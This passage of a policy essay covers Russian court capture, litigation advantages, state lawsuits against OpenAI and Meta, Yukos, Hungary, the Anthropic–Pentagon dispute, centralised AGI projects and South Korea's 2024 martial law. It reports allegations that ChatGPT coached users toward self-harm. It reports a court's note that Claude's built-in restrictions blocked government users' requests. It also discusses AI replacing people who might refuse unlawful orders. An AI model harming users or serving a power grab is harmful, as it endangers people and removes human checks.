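More systematic evidence comes from Russia, where a new bankruptcy law took effect in 1998. Any creditor could start proceedings over a debt of less than $5,000 that was three months overdue. The judge then chose between liquidating the firm and reorganising it under an outside manager, and could overrule the creditors. Reorganisation froze the firm's debts.

Russia's commercial courts were federal, but the federal government often underfunded them. Lambert-Mogiliansky, Sonin and Zhuravskaya (2000), in *Capture of Bankruptcy*, report that regional governors often paid the judges' bonuses and helped them find their next jobs. They argue that governors used this influence to help the managers of large local firms. A friendly judge could order a reorganisation that left the old managers in charge and let the firm stop paying its federal taxes and its creditors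 from outside the region.

The pattern of cases supports this. The firms that judges liquidated were small and unprofitable, as one would expect in bankruptcy, but the firms they reorganised produced five times as much as the average industrial firm. Oil and gas, chemicals and steel accounted for 80% of the reorganised firms' output, and firms in these industries were among the country's best performers.

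*Are Russian Commercial Courts Biased?* (2007), a later study by the same economists, compared regions while controlling for how insolvent the firms were and how good the judges were. Reorganisations were significantly more common where the governor was popular and where he was on bad terms with Moscow. A popular governor might have had honest reasons to save a large employer, but the results of reorganisation depended heavily on the judges. Reorganised firms did better than firms outside bankruptcy where the judges were good, but where the judges were poor, sales, productivity and product variety all grew more slowly in reorganised firms. The quality of the judges made more difference where the governor was popular.

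Regions with good judges may also have had better officials and accountants, so the study can't prove that the judges caused the difference. Still, court capture explains both findings better than honest rescues do.

The main loser here was the federal government, even though it was much stronger than any governor. It lost out because the governor paid the judge's bonuses and so had more power over that particular judge. Likewise, a national government could be far stronger than Northgate and still have less influence in a county where Northgate's data centre paid most of the taxes. Local influence over judges is one reason some countries have set up separate national courts for corruption cases.

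### Winning without breaking the law

An actor with good lawyers may not need influence over the judge. Marc Galanter's essay *Why the "haves" come out ahead* (1974) distinguishes "repeat players", such as insurance companies, who are in court all the time, from "one-shotters", such as injured drivers, who rarely go. Repeat players tend to be richer, but they would have some advantages even with equal money. According to *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999), they can anticipate challenges to a product, improve their strategy from one case to the next, and build informal relations with judges and clerks.

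Repeat players can also choose which cases to settle. Suppose fifty families sue Northgate over similar harms. Northgate pays the ten with the best evidence $2 million each, on condition that they keep the documents confidential, and takes the ten with the worst evidence to trial. Each family offered a settlement may be right to accept, since $2 million now is better than an even chance of $3 million in six years. This is all legal, but the published decisions will then all favour Northgate, and the next family's lawyer will advise them accordingly.

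Delay helps Northgate for much the same reason. A family with medical bills needs the money soon, while Northgate can earn interest on it until the case ends. If Northgate can also choose between courts, it will look for one with slower procedures or more favourable precedents.

*Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* reports that studies of American trial courts find governments win more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. Some of this gap may reflect which cases each side takes to trial. A company that settles every case it expects to lose will have an excellent record at trial, even if judges treat everyone alike. *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on Galanter's essay and the research it inspired, argues that no one had yet shown that being a repeat player matters in litigation.

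Many American companies use their terms of service to keep disputes out of court. The terms send disputes to a private arbitrator, with no jury and usually little access to the company's documents. Since 2011 the Supreme Court has let companies use these arbitration clauses to rule out class actions, in which many people sue together. Customers therefore remain one-shotters, people who only occasionally bring a legal claim. Someone who loses $200 because of a faulty AI agent has little reason to pursue the claim alone, even if a million other people lost the same amount.

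Defenders of arbitration point out that it can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit. Arbitration clauses also don't bind everyone who might sue an AI company. Someone who is harmed by Northgate's model but has never used it has usually not agreed to arbitrate. Neither has a state government, which can sue over harm to its residents even if all of them agreed to arbitrate. State law can also limit private settlements, as in Florida, which has a law against agreements that conceal a public hazard.

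### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are the closest thing in current AI law to the prosecutor in the table. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, in the first state suit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, hid serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

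On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, each in its own courts. Counting Florida, at least nine states have now done so. The eight states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. None of the courts has decided whether the allegations are true.

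The eight states are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards under consumer protection laws, which let a state act against a misleading claim without waiting for a disaster. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, this puts the suits somewhere between liability and regulation. These laws usually cap the penalty for each violation at a modest amount, but with millions of users the total could be large enough to be worth fighting for years.

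Eight separate courts are also harder to influence than one. If each state had a 40% chance of winning and the cases were independent, the chance that at least one would win would be about 98%. But the cases are not independent, because they share much of their evidence. A victory in Idaho would also mainly protect people in Idaho. Each attorney general has a limited budget and, in most states, has to win elections. A company that can't influence a judge could instead help fund the attorney general's opponent.

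The states' earlier case against Meta over social media addiction shows what a larger coalition can achieve. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). It also agreed to changes to Instagram and Facebook, including a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) counts 52 attorneys general in the coalition, from both parties. By contrast, seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

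Even so, the litigation against Meta took about three years, and the company settled in the middle of the trial. The trial was about whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. The states got money and safeguards sooner than they might have after a verdict and appeals, but they gave up a ruling on that question. Meta will owe the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). An AI developer would release several new models in three years, so a settlement might cover products it had already withdrawn.

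### Liability for a catastrophe

All these suits concern harms that have already happened, many of them to individual users. Some people also want to rely on liability to prevent AI catastrophes, because developers know more about their own models than any regulator does and liability would give them a reason to use that knowledge.

Catastrophes are difficult to deter through liability because they are rare and enormous. Suppose precautions costing $1 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. Under strict liability, Northgate would take them only if it expected to pay at least $1 trillion after a catastrophe. If an inspector could spot missing precautions half the time, a fine of just over $2 billion would be enough. Northgate would have far more reason to fight the trillion-dollar judgment than the fine, and a court would probably find the judgment much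 harder to impose.

An honest court can't fully solve this problem, because no company can pay more than it has. If Northgate were worth $500 billion, skipping the precautions would raise its expected damages by at most $500 million a year, half of what it would save. Compulsory insurance could help a little, but insurers have limited funds too. Damages deter a defence ministry even less. It may be immune from such claims, and if it does pay, taxpayers provide the money, not the officials who took the risk.

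Advance regulation needs precautions that an inspector can check. Glaeser and Shleifer have in mind rules about things like safety equipment and warning labels. An inspector can similarly check whether outsiders tested a model before Northgate ran it, or whether Northgate kept logs, but she can't easily check whether the model is safe. A company might follow every rule and still cause the accident, so only the threat of liability would give it a reason to do more than the rules required.

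### What discovery can find

The best argument for relying on courts is that lawsuits have exposed dangers regulators missed. American plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents before trial, a process called discovery. In 1999 a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued the chemical company DuPont. His lawyer, Rob Bilott, obtained more than 100,000 pages, which showed that DuPont had studied the dangers of the chemical PFOA for decades. Regulators knew little about PFOA at the time, and Bilott sent them what he had found.

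In 2005 DuPont paid $16.5 million to settle the federal regulator's claims that it had withheld information. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 private injury claims. That was about forty times the regulator's settlement, and the litigation began with one farmer. He was in a stronger position than the plaintiff in the table, because American lawyers can work for a share of the winnings and because documents one plaintiff obtains in discovery can help thousands of others sue.

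A juror serves in only one case, so a company can't offer her a promotion or threaten her career, as it could with a judge. It could still bribe or threaten her directly, as the foreman in Minneapolis found. Glaeser and Shleifer observe that by the end of the twentieth century American juries were awarding such large damages that companies had begun to ask for regulation to protect them. This fits their model, in which liability works well once subverting justice has become very expensive.

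Discovery could be just as useful against AI companies. Internal messages could support or refute Florida's claim that OpenAI suppressed safety warnings, and plaintiffs could use AI to read millions of them. But companies know this, so some may write less down or run fewer tests. The documents may also reveal little if the developer didn't understand its own model.

Discovery is also slow. DuPont's researchers had evidence that PFOA was toxic in the early 1960s, nearly forty years before the farmer sued, and most of the injured people waited almost two more decades for their money. A plaintiff can usually demand documents only after someone has been harmed. Discovery is still useful for harms that recur, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, because a verdict can protect the next user. It is much less useful against an accident that has to be prevented the first time.

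## When the state takes control of the powerful instead of judging them

A rich company can often hold out against a court, but it has much less chance against a government that directs the police, the tax office and the judges. Russia's oligarchs looked untouchable in 1996, but within ten years the state had jailed or exiled several of them and made the rest careful. The state used the law against owners who had displeased the president, but this did not bring the rule of law, because nobody could use the law against him.

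### Russia from the auctions to Yukos

In late 1995 the Russian government, short of money, borrowed from private banks and pledged shares in twelve large companies, mostly in oil and metals, as security. The bank that offered the largest loan in an auction held the shares and could sell them if the government failed to repay.

The banks that ran these "loans for shares" auctions usually won them. Menatep, the bank of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, lent $159 million against 45% of the oil company Yukos, only $9 million above the starting price. A further tender raised its stake to 78%, for a total of about $309 million. In the auction for Norilsk Nickel, a metals company, the organisers rejected a rival's bid of $355 million and accepted one of $170.1 million from their own side. The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders sold the shares to companies they controlled. Daniel Treisman argues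 in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010) that the prices were less scandalous than critics claim, given the risk that a later government would take the companies back.

That risk was real because the lenders could not sell the shares until September 1996, after a presidential election that the Communist Gennady Zyuganov seemed likely to win. Early that year, several leading bankers agreed to back Boris Yeltsin, whose support was then in single figures, and gave him money and favourable coverage on the television channels they controlled. He won in July with 54% of the vote. Vladimir Potanin, whose bank had won Norilsk Nickel, became a deputy prime minister. Another of the bankers, Boris Berezovsky, estimated that seven of them controlled half of the economy. *Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2007) cites a more careful estimate that 22 business groups controlled 40% in 2003.

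Most of the oligarchs also backed Vladimir Putin in 2000, when he ran on a promise of law and order. That July he met about twenty of them in the Kremlin. Nobody published the terms, but by most accounts he would leave the privatisations alone if the owners stayed out of politics.

Police had already arrested Vladimir Gusinsky, whose television channel had criticised Putin, in June. He agreed to sell his media company to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom, and a minister signed an annex to the deal that promised to drop the charges. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that the state had used his detention as a bargaining tactic.

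Khodorkovsky went on funding opposition parties and lobbying parliament against higher oil taxes. Police arrested him in October 2003, and the tax authorities then claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos for 2000 to 2004. In December 2004 the state auctioned the unit that produced about 60% of the company's oil. An unknown firm bought it for about $9.4 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft, once a minor producer, became the largest in the country.

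Two international bodies later examined the case and disagreed about the motive. The European Court ruled in 2011 that Yukos had avoided tax through shell companies. It also found that Russia had given the company too little time to prepare its defence, had imposed some penalties unlawfully, had enforced the debt too quickly, and had charged disproportionate fees. But it did not find enough proof that Russia had misused the proceedings to destroy the company. In 2014 the court awarded the shareholders about €1.87 billion.

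That same year, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague went further in a case the majority shareholders had brought under an energy treaty. It found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. It awarded the shareholders just over $50 billion, after cutting the damages by a quarter because the company's own tax abuses had contributed to its collapse. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge to the award in October 2025. Russia has refused to pay either sum.

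The two rulings probably differ largely because the European Court requires very strong evidence before it finds that a state acted in bad faith. Both are compatible with the possibility that Yukos was guilty and the state prosecuted it for other reasons.

### Why oligarchs might choose a ruler who can ruin them

The oligarchs' support for Putin looks foolish in hindsight. Guriev and Sonin's model explains why it may have been a reasonable gamble. Two oligarchs, A and B, each choose in every period between running their businesses productively and grabbing wealth through friendly judges and officials. These payoffs, A's first, are made up but satisfy the model's assumptions:

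| | B produces | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A produces | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| A grabs | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each oligarch gains 2 by grabbing, whatever the other does, so both grab and each gets 3. They would like someone to stop them both, because a ruler who protects property at a cost of 1 would leave them 9 to share instead of 6.

A weak ruler, whom either oligarch can remove alone, cannot do this. Each oligarch could remove him and grab 7 while the other was still producing, so the ruler would have to leave each of them at least 7. There is not enough for both, so he lets them grab.

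A strong ruler has popular support of his own, and only the two oligarchs together can remove him. He protects property because that gives him more to take. But he needs to keep only one oligarch content, so he can take everything from the other.

How bad this is for the oligarchs depends on their bargaining power. Let *q* be the chance that one of the oligarchs, and not the ruler, dictates the terms. If *G* is the total gain from protecting property and *r* is what each oligarch gets when both grab, and if replacing a ruler costs nothing, they choose a strong ruler when

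*G* ≥ *r* × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

Here *G* and *r* are both 3, so the oligarchs want a strong ruler only if *q* is at least one half. If *q* is a quarter, each oligarch averages 2.25 per period under a strong ruler and 3 under a weak one. They therefore choose the weak ruler, and the grabbing continues even though it wastes a third of what they could have had.

The oligarchs can replace a weak ruler who turns out to be a mistake, but not a strong one. When *q* is a quarter, a strong ruler expects 4.5 per period and each oligarch expects 2.25. If oligarch A proposes to overthrow the ruler, oligarch B can expect 3 from joining in. If B stays loyal, B and the ruler have 6.75 to divide between them, so the ruler can easily offer B more than 3. Guriev and Sonin point out the irony that the oligarchs' inability to cooperate leads them to bring in a strong ruler and also keeps him in power.

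Oligarchs cannot reverse the choice to install a strong ruler, so in an unpredictable economy they should prefer to wait, even when a strong ruler would be better for them on average. A foreign threat makes them more willing to accept a strong ruler if it reduces the returns to producing and to grabbing by the same amount, because they then have less to lose from expropriation while the gain from order is unchanged.

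The Russian evidence only illustrates the model. Of Berezovsky's seven bankers, one lost influence before Putin came to power, two, including Berezovsky, went into exile, and one went to prison. Guriev and Sonin suggest that high resource prices made the oligarchs want order so that they could invest, but they also argue that high prices can make grabbing more attractive. Unless someone measures which effect is larger, the model could explain either choice. It also leaves out everyone except oligarchs and rulers, and Putin had the support of voters and the security services regardless of what the oligarchs thought.

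### Hungary's loyal owners

Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's governing party in Hungary, had no oligarchs on the scale of Russia's to subdue, so it helped create its own. In 2010 it won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with a little over half of the vote, which was enough to change the constitution. It wrote a new one, enlarged the Constitutional Court and filled it with its own nominees, and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which emptied many senior posts at once. The EU's top court ruled against the retirement law in 2012, but by then other judges held many of those posts.

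Public contracts, many paid for by the EU, went disproportionately to businessmen close to the party. Lőrinc Mészáros, a gas fitter and the mayor of Orbán's home village, became the richest man in Hungary. In 2014 he credited God, luck and Viktor Orbán for his success. Lajos Simicska was the party's most important business ally until he fell out with Orbán in 2015. His construction company had won many state contracts, but soon after the falling-out it won almost none.

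The state could also reward people by leaving them alone. The EU's anti-fraud office found serious irregularities in street-lighting contracts won by a company that Orbán's son-in-law had partly owned. Hungarian police closed the case in 2018 without finding a crime. The same year, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation for free, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. Since owners rarely give away newspapers and radio stations, these had presumably held theirs on the understanding that the outlets would be available when the party needed them.

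In Hungary, politicians mostly chose the firms. This is close to the reverse of the state capture that Hellman and Kaufmann described, in which firms bought politicians, though the two become hard to tell apart once the same few people have been exchanging favours for ten years.

Unlike Russia's voters, Hungary's could still remove the government. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won more than two-thirds of the seats, again with a little over half of the vote. The loyal owners and their media could not prevent this, and Tisza benefited from an electoral system that Fidesz had designed to favour the largest party. EU pressure may also have helped. The EU had suspended €6.3 billion of funds in December 2022 over corruption and weak prosecution, and Magyar campaigned on getting the money released and joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office.

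The officials Fidesz had appointed stayed in office after it lost power, many with terms that ran well past the election. Magyar called on several of them to resign, including the president, Tamás Sulyok. If such officials stay, judges and prosecutors chosen for their loyalty to Orbán may protect his allies. A party with two-thirds of parliament can lawfully replace them by amending the constitution, as Fidesz did, but the next party with a large majority can then do the same to its appointees.

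The business class presents a similar problem, because investigating only owners who backed Fidesz would look selective, even though they won the suspicious contracts. The new government could defend those investigations better if it applied the same rules to the contracts it awards. An early conviction of someone like Mészáros would be weak evidence that the courts were independent again, much weaker than a ruling against Magyar's own government that the government then obeyed.

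### How selective enforcement produces obedience

Imagine a data law so strict that all five of a country's leading AI developers have broken it, and each could be fined $10 billion. A government that applied the law evenly would collect $50 billion but would then have no fines left to threaten the companies with. If it prosecuted only Northgate, the one developer that has been funding the opposition, it would collect $10 billion and could still threaten the other four. Each of them would rationally give up anything worth less than $10 billion to avoid being next. They might offer the government early access to their best models, lend engineers to the interior ministry, or stop employing the government's critics.

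A government that wants control therefore has a reason to keep laws that everyone breaks. It also has a reason to let the companies stay rich, since a bankrupt developer has no AI capability to offer it. An official who can use the capabilities of all five companies may end up with more than any one of their owners had.

But no prosecutor can pursue everyone, and it often makes sense to begin with the largest offender. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed Yukos's claim of discrimination because the company had not shown that Russia treated comparable taxpayers differently. A forced sale to the state or people close to it is a more telling sign than the choice of target, because it changes who is in control, whereas a fine only punishes a breach. It is also suspicious if the charges disappear when the owner changes his politics or gives up his company, as they did when Gusinsky agreed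 to sell.

AI may make a state takeover easier to complete. Rosneft still needed drillers and engineers after it got the oil fields, and many of them could have left. A government that seized a developer's strongest model and the data centres to run it could keep using the model even if every researcher resigned, although it might struggle to build the next one.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

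The closest American case so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The facts come mostly from Judge Rita Lin's August decision in the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without people, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans when they wrote the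 surveillance laws.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department then formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws.

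The government argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and that a supplier with a veto over operations has a power no voter gave it. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

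The department also had practical worries. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call it in real time to request an exception to one of its two limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. A commander has reason to want another supplier if the current one might object during an operation.

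Anthropic argues that the department was free to find another supplier and that the company repeatedly offered to help it switch. It calls the designations punishment for its public statements about AI safety. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company had no objection to the operation.

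The two courts were ruling on different laws, and their main findings were these:

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law that Congress passed because it was worried about attacks on the department's systems and networks | A broader supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
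| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Lawful in the circumstances, and any error was harmless |
| Result | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the exclusion from the department's supply chain in place |

Lin found the government's record "slim". The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. She also thought officials had not behaved like people who feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before declaring it a threat. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

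In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude "with noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company does. They answered the point about shutting models down by saying that the department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic trains each version to behave as it chooses. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the judges noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security users.

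Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She also worried that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier similarly criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

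Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse predicts a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

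### How far judges defer on national security

The split comes partly from differences in the laws' wording. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. A legislature that gives a minister a broadly worded power over "risk" therefore determines much of what a court can later do about it, perhaps without having had AI companies in mind.

The wording does not explain the disagreement about retaliation, since both courts were looking at the same officials and largely the same events. Lin compared the official reasons with what those officials were saying and doing at the time, while the majority gave more weight to the refused contract term. Both approaches can be exploited. If refusing a term is always enough to explain the government's action, the government can punish a critic by first demanding something it knows the critic will refuse. And any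 company could protect itself by publicly criticizing the government before it turns down a contract, if such criticism protects a supplier.

The government also benefited from the timing. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The majority later held that the company could not complain about the lack of advance notice, because it had since been given a chance to respond and had not changed the secretary's mind. The ruling gives the department less reason to hear from a company before acting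 against it.

This is still much less severe than the Yukos case. The government arrested nobody and took no shares, and Anthropic won most of its claims in one of the two courts. But the cases share a demand backed by a penalty that reaches beyond the contract in dispute. Hegseth's original order would have cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, even for work unrelated to defence. Lin blocked that order, leaving a much narrower exclusion. The government says the surviving designation only stops the department from buying from Anthropic, which would not amount to controlling the company.

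The dispute also shows a risk in trusting the companies instead. If Claude had been the only adequate model, Anthropic's two conditions would have bound a democracy's armed forces without a vote. Many people may like those conditions, but another company could choose worse ones. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and this competition limited the company's power over the state. The courts played a similar role in limiting the state's power over Anthropic.

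### A single government-led project

Some people would avoid such disputes by putting the most advanced AI development inside one state project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would eventually run one.

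The case for state control is fairly strong. A state can protect a model from foreign spies better than a company can. A single state-run project would have no domestic rival to race against, so it could stop for a few months to fix a safety problem. The people in charge would also answer, at least formally, to elected officials rather than shareholders.

Forethought, a research group, considered these arguments in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) and opposed centralising, mainly because it would concentrate power. The state, which already controls the police and the army, would also control the best AI. The Anthropic case shows some of the checks that would be lost. The supplier that refused the department had the money and the motive to sue, and its lawsuit made the memorandum and the emails public. Inside a single project, an engineer who objected to domestic surveillance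 could resign or break secrecy law. She would have no contract to enforce, and might never learn what the system was doing.

Guriev and Sonin's point about irreversible choices applies here too. It is probably easier to merge several projects than to break up one that a government has come to depend on. Suppose centralising has a 70% chance of turning out well, worth 10, and a 30% chance of turning out badly, worth −20. Centralising now is worth 1 on average, which is better than never doing it. But if waiting a year would reveal how it would turn out, and would reduce the gain from 10 to 7, waiting would be worth 4.9 on average.

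Supporters can reply that the loss from the delay might be far greater than 3 if a rival country is close behind. In this example, centralising at once is better if that loss is more than about 8.6. They can also say that a year may reveal very little, because people tend to discover only afterwards whether a government would abuse such a project.

The argument against centralising AI development under the state is weaker if the market has already concentrated it in one company. With five developers at the frontier, a state project removes five independent owners who might refuse an unlawful order, or at least challenge it in court. If Northgate is the only developer left, keeping development private preserves only one owner who can refuse the state, and that owner may be too powerful for the state to refuse.

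## When carrying out orders no longer needs people

Judges who rule against a company or government that controls the strongest AI need others to carry out the ruling. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* in 1788 that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment".

People who defy the law, like the courts that rule against them, have needed others to carry out their orders. A president who wants to close a parliament needs soldiers to surround it, and a company that wants to ignore a shutdown order needs engineers to keep the machines running. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. AI could replace them, as well as the people who would enforce court rulings.

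### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or similar emergency but requires him to lift it if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a late-night broadcast, accusing opposition lawmakers of collaborating with North Korean communists. The opposition held 192 of the Assembly's 300 seats, more than the 151 votes needed to require him to lift it.

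| Time (approximate) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law. |
| 10:50 p.m. | Police begin closing the Assembly's gates. They let members in for a while, then shut everyone out. Many members climb the fence. |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree banning all political activity takes effect. |
| 11:50 p.m. | Special forces start landing in the grounds by helicopter. |
| 12:35 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building. Staff hold them off with furniture and fire extinguishers. |
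| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 members present, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, vote to end martial law. Troops soon begin to leave. |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet lifts martial law. |

Soldiers were in the building for almost half an hour before the vote, and they could surely have stopped it by force. Prosecutors later counted about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police deployed that night.

The clearest account of why they did not stop it comes from the trial of five commanders, which Choi (2026) describes in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*. Yoon told Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, to have members carried out of the chamber one by one, and the court found that Lee passed such an order to a subordinate. Nobody carried it out. One of Lee's officers, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, has testified that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

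The court gave Lee some credit for sending his troops unarmed, and gave the army chief of staff, Park An-su, credit for forbidding the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds. But it attributed the lack of violence at the Assembly to soldiers and field commanders who did their jobs half-heartedly, and to citizens who resisted. Few soldiers mutinied. Most turned up as ordered and then did as little as they could, which was enough because the Assembly needed only about two and a half hours.

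Other people did what Yoon wanted. Police sealed the gates a second time after reading the decree. Yeo In-hyung, who led military counterintelligence, organised teams to arrest politicians, and his notes listed 14 people to detain. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, sought ministers' signatures and discussed cutting off power and water to some media outlets. If the soldiers had cooperated as fully as the police, the vote might well have failed.

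Politicians on Yoon's side mattered too. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that leaders of his own party at first repudiated the troop deployment, which is roughly what Weingast's game requires of the favoured group. Their resistance didn't last, and most of the party boycotted the first impeachment vote four days later. The second vote succeeded with 204 votes, only four more than needed.

### How the courts' rulings took effect

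Yoon's impeachment then went to the Constitutional Court, which held that judges could review a declaration of martial law even if it was a highly political decision, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. On April 4, 2025, the court unanimously removed Yoon from office. Courthouse News reports that some of his supporters outside shouted that they wanted to kill the judges, who were under extra police protection. But the presidential office lowered its flag within 20 minutes of the ruling, according to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law.

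Nobody had to use force, because a ruling that removes a president mainly requires other people to stop obeying him. An order to arrest him is harder to carry out. In January 2025, Yoon's security guards had blocked investigators at his residence for more than five hours. Police came back twelve days later in much larger numbers, after warning that anyone who resisted could face arrest and promising leniency to those who cooperated. Most of the guards stood aside because they had jobs and freedom to lose.

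The later verdicts have made it more dangerous to obey such orders:

- In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors want the death penalty on appeal.
- In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for using the guards to resist arrest, according to Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.
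- In September the five commanders received between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The shortest sentence went to Kwak Jong-keun, who had cooperated with investigators from an early stage.
- In December an appeals court gave Yoon 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

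The New Indian Express' *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* (2026) reports that in November the Supreme Court called martial law unconstitutional, but ordered a retrial on one of Han's two insurrection convictions because the evidence of intent was too weak. This is some evidence that these trials are more than revenge by the new government.

Human refusal is still not very reliable. In May 1980, South Korean paratroopers obeyed orders to crush an uprising in Gwangju and killed well over a hundred civilians. The general behind the crackdown, Chun Doo-hwan, ruled until 1988. Soldiers in 2024 had grown up in a democracy and knew a court had convicted Chun in 1996, but another generation might behave differently.

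### A company with its own army

The East India Company, a London trading company with a monopoly on English trade with Asia, had roughly 200,000 soldiers by the early 1800s, most of them Indian. It conquered much of India after 1757 and collected Bengal's taxes from 1765. Parliament took 85 years to bring it fully under control.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the Company £1.4 million to save it from bankruptcy, made the directors show ministers their letters from India, and set up a governor-general and a court in Calcutta |
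| 1784 | Created a Board of Control through which ministers could direct its civil and military policy |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India |
| 1833 | Made it stop trading altogether and govern India on the Crown's behalf |
| 1853 | Took away its right to choose India's civil servants |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown |

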